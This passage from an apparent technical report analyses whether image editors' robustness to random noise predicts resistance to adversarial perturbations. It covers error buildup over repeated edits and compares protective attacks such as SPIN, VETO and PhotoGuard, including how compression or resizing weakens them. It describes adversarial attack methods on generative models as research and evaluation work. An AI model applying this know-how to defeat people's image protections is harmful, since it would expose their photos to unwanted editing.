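LLaVA-1.5 is much more robust to noise than the other model. The gap is smaller for blur and digital damage, and the order reverses for weather effects. On GQA, by contrast, LLaVA-1.5 loses less performance under all four kinds of damage, so noise would have predicted the ranking correctly. How well noise predicts the ranking may therefore depend on the task as well as the damage. The same could be true of editors, for instance if changing printed text depends more on fine detail than repainting a wall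 does.

For networks that produce pictures, the best evidence is still Shi and colleagues' portrait-to-sketch experiment. Training with Gaussian noise helped with every kind of random noise, but not with blur or moderate JPEG compression.

### Repeated edits

Most people make more than one edit to an image. They may ask for a red car, then a different sky, then the removal of a passer-by, and each new edit starts from the editor's previous output. Every unwanted change therefore becomes part of the next input. This makes a chain of edits a realistic test of robustness to disturbances introduced by the editor itself.

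A simple model shows what a noise test can and can't say about such a chain. Suppose a null edit of the original picture adds an error b, and a fraction a of any difference already in the input survives each edit. After m null edits, the total error is

eₘ = b · (1 + a + a² + … + aᵐ⁻¹)

A noise test gives information about a but not about b, because b cancels out when the clean edit is compared with the noisy one. An editor could therefore be perfectly steady under noise and still make every picture slightly yellower.

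Even a noise test's estimate of a, the fraction of an existing difference that survives each edit, may be misleading, because it mostly describes fine detail. Suppose each edit adds an error of 2 levels. If half of the existing difference survives each time, the total never exceeds 4 levels. If all of it survives, the total reaches 20 levels after ten edits. An editor might halve grain but leave a colour shift untouched, so the colour error would reach 20 levels even though the noise test suggested a limit of 4.

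In *Déjà-VAE*, Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues (2026) separated two causes of this accumulation. The first is the encoder and decoder, because each time the software saves an edited picture and encodes it again, the new latent differs slightly from the old one. To measure this without any editing, they encoded and decoded 179 pictures 25 times each. With Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder and decoder, the PSNR fell by 12.5 dB between the fifth and twenty-fifth cycles.

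That fall means the RMS error was about 4.2 times as large after five times as many cycles. If each cycle had added an independent random error of the same size, and later cycles had left earlier errors unchanged, the total would have grown by a factor of only √5, or about 2.2. The errors must therefore have pointed in similar directions from one cycle to the next, or later cycles must have enlarged earlier errors.

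Libman and colleagues removed most of this loss without retraining the model. They modified the encoder and decoder so that encoding a decoded picture returns the same latent, apart from rounding. The first cycle can still change a picture, but later cycles barely change it. With this correction, PSNR fell by only 0.6 dB over the same 20 cycles.

The second cause is the editor's own drift. To reduce it, they compare the latents before and after each edit, split the difference into coarse and fine patterns, and undo the changes that are small enough to look like drift. The table shows the LPIPS distance from the original after repeated null edits with FLUX.2 Klein. The two columns come from separate experiments with different pictures, so figures are comparable only within a column.

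| How the picture passes from one edit to the next | After 10 null edits | After 50 null edits |
|---|---|---|
| As pixels, with no correction | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| As pixels, with the encoder and decoder corrected | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| As pixels, with drift corrected | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| As a latent, with no correction | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| As a latent, with drift corrected | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Passing the latent directly from one edit to the next skips the encoder and decoder, but most of the damage remains, so the editor itself causes much of it. Correcting only the drift isn't enough, because re-encoding keeps adding new errors to the picture that the correction uses as its reference. With both corrections, the distance after ten edits in the pixel version fell to 0.16.

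A method that blocked every change would look perfect on null edits, so Libman and colleagues also alternated real edits with instructions to undo them. FLUX.2 Klein completed both the edit and the undo in 89% of cases without the corrections and in 87% with them. The corrections are less suitable for edits that change the whole picture. In a test of six such edits, suppressing small changes weakened all six and almost completely reversed one of them, a change of style.

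In the same measurements, drift in FLUX.2 Klein's latents was about three times as strong in the coarsest patterns as in the finest, whereas independent noise would be equally strong in both. In a picture, coarse drift can appear as a gradual shift in colour or brightness. Random grain with a standard deviation of 5 levels changes the average of a 64-by-64-pixel area by only about 0.08 levels, because the brighter and darker pixels largely cancel out. If drift makes every pixel in the area one level darker, the average falls by a full level, and it falls by another if the next edit does the same.

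Some editors also add visible patterns. *ExpressEdit* compares its method with Nano Banana 2 Pro on a drawing of a character through eight edits in a row, including new eye colours, a smile, a pink bow and a hairpin. Nano Banana 2 Pro's small errors built up until they visibly corrupted the whole drawing, and it also failed to make the character wink. ExpressEdit left the areas outside each edit clean. In a 100-step run, it caused damage only around the edge of the selected area, and one further edit repaired it.

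This is a single example without scores, chosen by the developers of one of the two methods. The methods also work differently. ExpressEdit's user selects the area to change by hand and the software keeps the other pixels, while Nano Banana 2 Pro received only a written instruction and produced the whole picture again. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that protecting unedited pixels helps than that one model handles noise better.

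A tester can measure how errors accumulate by running ten null edits in a row on each photograph, with a new seed each time, and recording the RMS distance from the original after every edit. If the distance grows roughly in proportion to the number of edits, the errors are probably adding up in the same direction. Growth closer to the square root of that number suggests the errors are largely independent, and a curve that levels off shows the editor is approaching a picture it no longer changes much. The tester should also record the average colour of large areas, because a gradual tint can be obvious to a viewer while the RMS distance is still small.

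## Whether noise robustness predicts resistance to adversarial perturbations

Unlike random noise, an adversarial perturbation comes from a search for a change that makes the edit go wrong. A low amplification ratio describes an editor's response to typical disturbances, so the editor may still fail on the unusual ones that such a search targets. If noise robustness did predict resistance to attacks, a test on a few dozen noisy pictures could replace a computationally intensive attack.

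### The average and the worst case

For a small enough change δ to the source, an editor with a fixed seed behaves almost linearly:

G(x + δ) ≈ G(x) + J·δ

The Jacobian J describes how each output value responds to each input value. If the source and the output both have d colour values, any disturbance is a sum of d separate patterns, and the editor multiplies the strength of each pattern by its own factor. These factors are J's singular values, σ₁ to σ_d, listed from largest to smallest.

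Independent noise of standard deviation τ puts the same average energy, τ², into every pattern. The expected squared length of the noise is therefore dτ². By the trace formula from the discussion of null edits, the expected squared length of the output change is τ²(σ₁² + … + σ_d²). An attacker who only has to limit the total energy would put all of it into the first pattern. The two gains are

- random gain = √( (σ₁² + … + σ_d²) / d ) = ‖J‖_F / √d
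- worst-case gain = σ₁

The Frobenius norm, ‖J‖_F, is the square root of the sum of J's squared entries. The random gain is the amplification ratio measured in a test with weak noise.

A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. The table starts with an editor whose singular values are all 0.1, then raises some of them to 10.

| Singular values raised to 10 | Random gain | Worst-case gain |
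|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1006 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.151 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.13 | 10 |

If an editor is sensitive to one pattern, noise with an RMS of 5 levels changes its output by 0.503 levels, compared with 0.5 without that sensitivity, and no tester would notice the difference. A perturbation with the same energy, all in that pattern, changes the output by 50 levels. Testing more noise draws doesn't help much, because each draw puts only about one part in 786,432 of its energy into the pattern.

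A noise test can still expose a fragile editor, because the worst-case gain can't be lower than the random gain. An editor with an amplification ratio of 3 under weak noise must have a worst-case gain of at least 3. But the test can't show that an editor is robust, because the worst-case gain can be much higher than the random gain. If the ratio is 0.1, the worst-case gain could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.1 · √d, or about 89.

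Most perturbation budgets limit the change to each colour value instead of the total energy, which can protect an editor whose weakness is confined to a small area. If the sensitive pattern has a gain of 10 and is spread evenly over the whole picture, a perturbation of 8 levels per value could change the output by 80 levels. If the pattern covers only a number plate that fills 1% of the picture, the same limit allows an RMS change of 8 levels over the whole output, which could still make the plate unreadable.

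### Where the linear model fails

The formula holds for very small changes, and protective perturbations are often too large for it. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, protected 40 photographs at several perturbation limits and edited them with FLUX.2 Klein. Raising the limit from 2 to 8 levels increased the average LPIPS between edits of the protected and clean photographs from 0.356 to 0.482. In a linear editor, the pixel difference between the edits would have quadrupled. LPIPS isn't proportional to pixel difference, but the small increase suggests that a perturbation of 2 levels had already caused most of the change in the edits.

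One reason is that the amount the output can change is limited. If two unrelated photographs have the same average brightness and each has a standard deviation of 50 levels, they differ by an RMS of about 71 levels. Once an attack has replaced the picture with something unrelated, a stronger perturbation can add little to the difference.

The linear model can also understate the damage. A small perturbation may have no effect until it crosses a threshold, such as the point where the editor starts to paint the wheels as well as the car's body. J also depends on the photograph, the instruction and the seed, so a worst-case gain measured for one edit may not hold for another.

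### Noise and adversarial error in classifiers

The best argument for using noise tests to predict resistance to attacks comes from research on image classifiers. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "car" whenever a certain score is positive. The smallest change that produces a wrong label shifts the pixel values in the direction that lowers the score fastest. Random noise is almost perpendicular to that direction, with only about 1/√d of its length along it, where d is the number of pixel values in the image.

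Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Robustness of classifiers* that when the boundary between two labels is nearly flat, random noise has to be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label, where d is the number of values in the picture. For a picture with 786,432 values, the factor is about 887. Since the factor is the same for all such classifiers on pictures of the same size, a classifier that withstands more noise also withstands stronger attacks.

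Ford and colleagues made a related argument in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). If noise of standard deviation τ causes a share p of the copies of a picture to get the wrong label, and the boundary is flat, the distance to the boundary is

τ · Φ⁻¹(1 − p)

Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. With noise of 10 levels and an error rate of 1%, the distance is about 23 levels, measured as the length of the whole perturbation. A typical noise pattern has a length of about 8,900 levels. If the boundary is curved, the formula gives an upper limit instead, and at least half of the noisy copies have a wrongly labelled picture within that distance. Ford and colleagues concluded that errors under noise and adversarial examples are signs of the same weakness.

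Randomized smoothing adds noise with standard deviation τ to many copies of a picture, classifies them all and takes the most common label. If a share q of the noisy copies gets that label, no perturbation shorter than τ · Φ⁻¹(q) can change the majority. With noise of 10 levels and 99% agreement, this guarantee covers a length of about 23 levels. A perturbation that moves every value by 8 levels has a length of about 7,100. Covering it at the same rate of agreement would take noise with a standard deviation of about 3,050 levels, twelve times the entire pixel scale.

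These classifier results depend on conditions that editors don't fully meet. A two-label classifier has a single score, so its Jacobian has only one row and one singular value above zero, and its worst-case gain is always √d times its random gain. An editor with 786,432 outputs can have many different sets of singular values, so one gain can change without the other. The classifier results therefore don't reliably predict how much an editor's output changes. They may apply better to edit success, if success depends on one score that changes smoothly with the picture.

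Even then, p has to be the failure rate for one photograph, one instruction and one seed. If 10% of noisy edits fail across a whole test, the failures may all come from a few photographs that the editor never edits correctly, in which case 10% can't be used as p for the others. If a photograph's edit succeeds in all 12 noisy runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval).

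Smoothing's guarantee also covers only the majority vote, not the original network. Voting works for a classifier's labels, but an editor's users want one picture, and averaging many different edits would blur it. A tester could instead take a majority vote over the judge's verdicts on whether the edits succeeded, but the guarantee would then cover only that majority verdict, and any single edit could still fail.

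### Comparing attacks with random noise

The most useful experiments on editors compare an adversarial perturbation with random noise of the same energy. Without that control, a large effect could mean that the editor is sensitive to any disturbance of that size. Applying the same limit to how much each value can change isn't enough, because a perturbation that changes every value by the maximum has three times the energy of noise drawn uniformly within that limit.

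A tester can make a closer control by randomly flipping the signs of the values in the adversarial perturbation, which keeps the size of every change but destroys the pattern. A perturbation computed for a different photograph is a useful second control because it has a similar balance of coarse and fine detail.

Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Image Destruction*, included random noise in a test of 16 networks that colourise, sharpen, denoise, enlarge or translate pictures. They used two attacks with a limit of 8 levels. One disrupts the network's internal features, and the other directly maximises the change in its output. Their vulnerability index is

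VI = Q_in / Q_out

where Q_in is the PSNR between the clean and perturbed inputs, and Q_out the PSNR between the two outputs. An index of 1 means that the output changed as much as the input, and a higher index means that it changed more.

Uniform random noise within ±8 levels gave an index near 1, while both attacks gave an index well above 1 on most networks. The exceptions were the denoisers, which resisted both attacks, and the deblurring network, which resisted only the attack on internal features. Three CycleGAN models with the same design and training method also differed in vulnerability to attack. The model that turns horses into zebras was the most vulnerable, and the one that turns apples into oranges was the least. A user could not have predicted this difference from a noise index near 1.

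The index is a coarse measure, however, because it divides one decibel figure by another. For uniform noise within ±8 levels, which has a PSNR of 34.8 dB, an index of 0.9 corresponds to an amplification ratio of 0.64, and an index of 1.1 to a ratio of 1.44. Differences of that size could matter in a noise test, but both values would look close to 1 on a chart. Because the index uses the measured input PSNR, it partly accounts for unequal energy, but the same index can correspond to different amplification ratios at different input levels.

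The denoisers provide some support for a link between noise robustness and resistance to attacks. They were trained to remove Gaussian noise, and they were also the hardest to attack. Choi and colleagues suggest that the denoisers remove anything unrelated to the picture's content, including the adversarial perturbation. An editor that strongly cleans its input might resist attacks in the same way, but it would also remove grain that the user wanted to keep.

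*SPIN* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for instruction-based editors. Their method estimates the finished edit from an early denoising step, for each of four random continuations, and changes the photograph to push those estimates away from the clean photograph's edit. They tested it on InstructPix2Pix and an editor based on Stable Diffusion 3, using 500 pictures and limiting the perturbation to 8 levels. Each comparison used the same instruction and seed for the clean and perturbed pictures, as in the paired design recommended earlier. These seeds were different from those used to create the perturbation.

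The table shows their average PSNR values converted to RMS changes. It includes two older protective methods, PhotoGuard's encoder attack and EditShield, both designed to shift the picture's latent.

| Perturbation | Stable Diffusion 3: RMS change | Stable Diffusion 3: LPIPS | InstructPix2Pix: RMS change | InstructPix2Pix: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23 levels | 0.280 | 26 levels | 0.195 |
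| EditShield | 26 levels | 0.318 | 40 levels | 0.420 |
| PhotoGuard | 29 levels | 0.325 | 51 levels | 0.559 |
| SPIN | 70 levels | 0.673 | 72 levels | 0.697 |

SPIN's perturbation changed the output about three times as much as the random one did, and greater energy is unlikely to be the reason. On the Stable Diffusion 3 editor, protected pictures had an average PSNR of 35.44 dB, which corresponds to an RMS perturbation of 4.3 levels. Gu and colleagues do not state the distribution of their random perturbation, but its RMS would be 4.6 levels if it was uniform up to the limit and 8 if every value was at the limit. It would have had less energy than SPIN's only if its values were concentrated closer to zero than in a uniform distribution.

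Random noise also had a large effect in this experiment. If its RMS was 4.6 to 8 levels, both editors amplified it roughly three to six times. Neither editor would look robust in a noise test, although the study does not report how much a new seed alone changes the output. The gap between random and adversarial perturbations may be larger in editors that damp noise, because an output that has already changed by 70 levels has little room to change further.

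The experiment tested only two editors, so it provides little evidence about whether noise robustness can rank editors by their resistance to adversarial perturbations. Measured by RMS, InstructPix2Pix is slightly more sensitive than the Stable Diffusion 3 editor to both random noise and SPIN. Measured by LPIPS, the Stable Diffusion 3 editor is clearly more sensitive to random noise but slightly less sensitive to SPIN.

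PhotoGuard's advantage over random noise depends on the editor. On InstructPix2Pix, it changed the output about twice as much as random noise did. On the Stable Diffusion 3 editor, it changed the output by 29 levels, compared with 23 for random noise. PhotoGuard's perturbation had an RMS of 6.6 levels, so relative to its size it may have disturbed this editor no more than random noise did. Qiu and colleagues also found a modest difference on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

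Random noise may also be a weak test because little of its energy is in the patterns that affect an editor most. Guo and colleagues added noise to eight photographs in one band of detail at a time and edited them with FLUX.2 Klein. The coarsest patterns changed the edit most, and the effect declined towards the finest. Noise drawn independently for each pixel has only about 3% of its energy in patterns below a fifth of the highest frequency, while an attacker can concentrate on them. A noise test that includes coarse grain would therefore be closer to an attack on this editor, though it would still not search for the worst pattern. The most damaging patterns differ between networks. In Choi and colleagues' tests, coarse perturbations did more damage to the deblurring network, while fine ones did more to networks that enlarge pictures.

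### Attacks on newer editors

*VETO* tests two newer open editors, FLUX.2 and FIBO-EDIT, but has no random-noise control. Both editors copy details from the source through attention, a mechanism that lets each part of the new picture draw on selected parts of the source. VETO's perturbation spreads this attention over many places, so the editor can no longer pick out the right details. The person protecting the picture doesn't need to know what editing instruction will be given later.

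Half of the benchmark's 300 edits change something within the original scene, and half move its subject into a new scene. A model judged whether each edit followed the instruction, kept the subject recognisable and had no serious visual faults. All perturbations in the table have a limit of 4 levels for FLUX.2 and 12 for FIBO-EDIT. The DeContext method reduces the total attention to the source.

| Perturbation | FLUX.2, same scene | FLUX.2, new scene | FIBO-EDIT, same scene | FIBO-EDIT, new scene |
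|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 83.3% | 67.3% | 48.7% |
| PhotoGuard | 58.0% | 38.7% | 56.0% | 35.3% |
| EditShield | 26.0% | 23.3% | 52.7% | 46.7% |
| DeContext | 58.7% | 66.0% | 10.0% | 29.3% |
| VETO | 0.7% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 14.7% |

The other attacks can partly substitute for random noise. For FLUX.2 edits within the same scene, VETO's perturbation had an RMS of 3.7 levels and DeContext's had 2.8. With a limit of 32, DeContext's RMS rose to 7.8 levels, more than twice VETO's, but 20.7% of the edits still succeeded. The pattern of the perturbation therefore matters more than its energy. The comparison can't show how much of the damage random noise would have done, because DeContext's perturbation was also found by a search.

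Human judges confirmed the main result. They accepted 89.3% of FLUX.2's edits within the same scene without VETO protection and 0.7% with it. For new scenes, the rate fell from 88.7% to 7.3%. A perturbation of 4 levels is smaller than many of the changes in this report's example of faint Gaussian noise. If a test with that noise found only a small effect, it would therefore be a poor guide to how FLUX.2 behaves under attack.

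Gu and colleagues also measured success, but their figures are harder to interpret. They counted a protected edit as stopped if two judge models both rated it as missing the instruction or badly damaged. By this count, SPIN stopped 90% of edits on the Stable Diffusion 3 editor and 94% on InstructPix2Pix. They give no corresponding rate for random noise or unprotected pictures, and both editors would have failed some of these tasks anyway. The rate can also differ widely between methods that change the output by similar amounts. On the Stable Diffusion 3 editor, two older methods, AdvDM and Mist, gave PSNRs of 13.5 and 14.1 dB but stopped 84% and 56% of the edits.

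The main comparison in *PREEMPT* (Tang and Bharati, 2026) has a clean control but no random-noise control. Tang and Bharati edited protected and unprotected pictures with InstructPix2Pix, with perturbations limited to 12 levels, and measured how similar the results were to the original in content, style or facial identity. Average similarity was 0.73 without protection, 0.45 with PhotoGuard and 0.27 with AdvDM. Random noise of the same strength might also have lowered the score, so the comparison shows that the perturbations disrupt edits but not how much of the disruption depends on their pattern.

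### What a failed attack leaves open

An editor may survive an attack because it is robust, or because the attack was too weak or aimed at the wrong part of the model. In the table above, EditShield reduced FIBO-EDIT's success within the same scene from 67.3% to 52.7%, while VETO, with the same limit, reduced it to 5.3%. A tester who had tried only EditShield would have overestimated the editor's resistance.

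The choice of attack can reverse a comparison between editors. In a smaller *VETO* experiment with 30 edits per editor and a limit of 4 levels for both, DeContext left FLUX.2 with 75% of its normal success rate and FIBO-EDIT with 59%. With VETO, the figures were 8% and 47%. FLUX.2 looks slightly more robust under DeContext and much less robust under VETO, though with so few edits the smaller DeContext difference could easily be due to chance.

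An attack can also fail because the search stopped too soon. With a limit of 32 levels, FLUX.2 succeeded on 40.0% of the same 30 edits after DeContext ran for 100 search steps, but on only 6.7% after 800 steps. The longer search took more than 22 minutes per picture on a data-centre graphics processor, so computing time is a plausible reason for stopping early. On FIBO-EDIT, however, more steps made DeContext weaker at some limits.

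Changing the instruction can also weaken a perturbation's effect. SPIN's search uses one instruction per picture. When Gu and colleagues tried five others, the RMS change fell from about 70 to 51 levels on the Stable Diffusion 3 editor and from 72 to 50 on InstructPix2Pix. Both changes are still about twice those from their random perturbation, which they appear to have tested only with the original instructions.

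Ordinary processing can have a much greater effect. The next table gives the success rate of FLUX.2's edits on protected pictures as a percentage of its rate on unprotected pictures with the same processing. The last row is for a version of VETO whose search included randomly processed copies of the picture.

| VETO perturbation | LPIPS from the original | No processing | Cropping | Resizing | JPEG | JPEG and resizing |
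|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit 4 | 0.054 | 4% | 96% | 93% | 99% | 102% |
| Limit 16 | 0.382 | 1% | 74% | 79% | 87% | 91% |
| Limit 16, with processed copies | 0.420 | 2% | 10% | 2% | 10% | 16% |

At the lower limit, compression restored FLUX.2's success to almost its normal rate. The editor had not changed, so its apparent resistance came entirely from the processing. At the higher limit, including processed copies in the search made the attack effective again and raised the LPIPS distance from the original image only slightly, though the perturbation was already much more visible than at the lower limit. A tester who uploads an adversarial picture to a commercial service may see the same false resistance if the service compresses or resizes its input.

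Guo and colleagues explain why resizing weakens some perturbations so much. Searching for a perturbation at the photograph's full resolution tends to produce fine detail that resembles independent noise, so shrinking the photograph averages most of it away. On photographs of about 2 megapixels, one such perturbation changed FLUX.2 Klein's edits by 0.157 LPIPS without resizing, 0.077 after shrinking to half the width and 0.044 after shrinking to a third.

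Their own method repeatedly strengthens the perturbation at the image size it currently protects least. On 160 larger photographs, with the perturbation limited to 4 levels, the LPIPS between clean and protected edits was 0.463 after shrinking to half the width and 0.466 after shrinking to an eighth. For Mist, computed at a fixed size of about 1 megapixel, LPIPS fell from 0.222 at half the width to 0.097 at an eighth. JPEG compression still weakened the new method's protection, reducing its lowest score across the tested sizes from 0.398 to 0.150 in a test on 40 photographs.

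Tang and Bharati reach a more optimistic conclusion about routine processing, but they didn't test whether the processed pictures still resisted editing. They applied compression, blur or cropping to protected pictures and compared the results with the clean originals. Pictures protected by PhotoGuard had a similarity to the originals of 0.900 before processing and 0.890 after the stronger JPEG compression, compared with 0.975 for compressed pictures without protection. This suggests that traces of the perturbation survive compression, but it doesn't show that they can still disrupt an edit. The results for VETO suggest that they often can't.

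Processing is also an imperfect defence for networks that produce pictures. Choi and colleagues found that JPEG compression reduced their vulnerability index more than the other defences they tried, but the index stayed above 1 and compression did the most harm to the networks' normal results. The same trade-off could affect an editor, because compression removes some of the detail that a faithful edit should keep.

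Perturbations made for one model can also work on closely related models. *VETO* took pictures protected against a compressed version of FLUX.2 and tested them on four other versions, whose success rates fell from between 66.7% and 76.7% to between 1.3% and 6.0%. Protecting a picture against both FLUX.2 and FIBO-EDIT took a joint search with access to both. With the perturbation limited to 12 levels, success fell to 1.7% and 7.7%, respectively. Guo and colleagues found that the effect weakened gradually within the FLUX.2 family, whose members share an encoder. The average LPIPS was 0.489 for the 4-billion-parameter Klein model and 0.442 for the much larger FLUX.2-dev.

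Two attacks on the same editor, FLUX.2 Klein, had very different effects. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the ACE perturbation changed Klein's edits no more than random noise did, which could have been mistaken for robustness. In *VETO*, a perturbation of at most 4 levels, computed for a different FLUX.2 model, reduced the success rate of the 4-billion-parameter Klein model from 70.0% to 4.3%.
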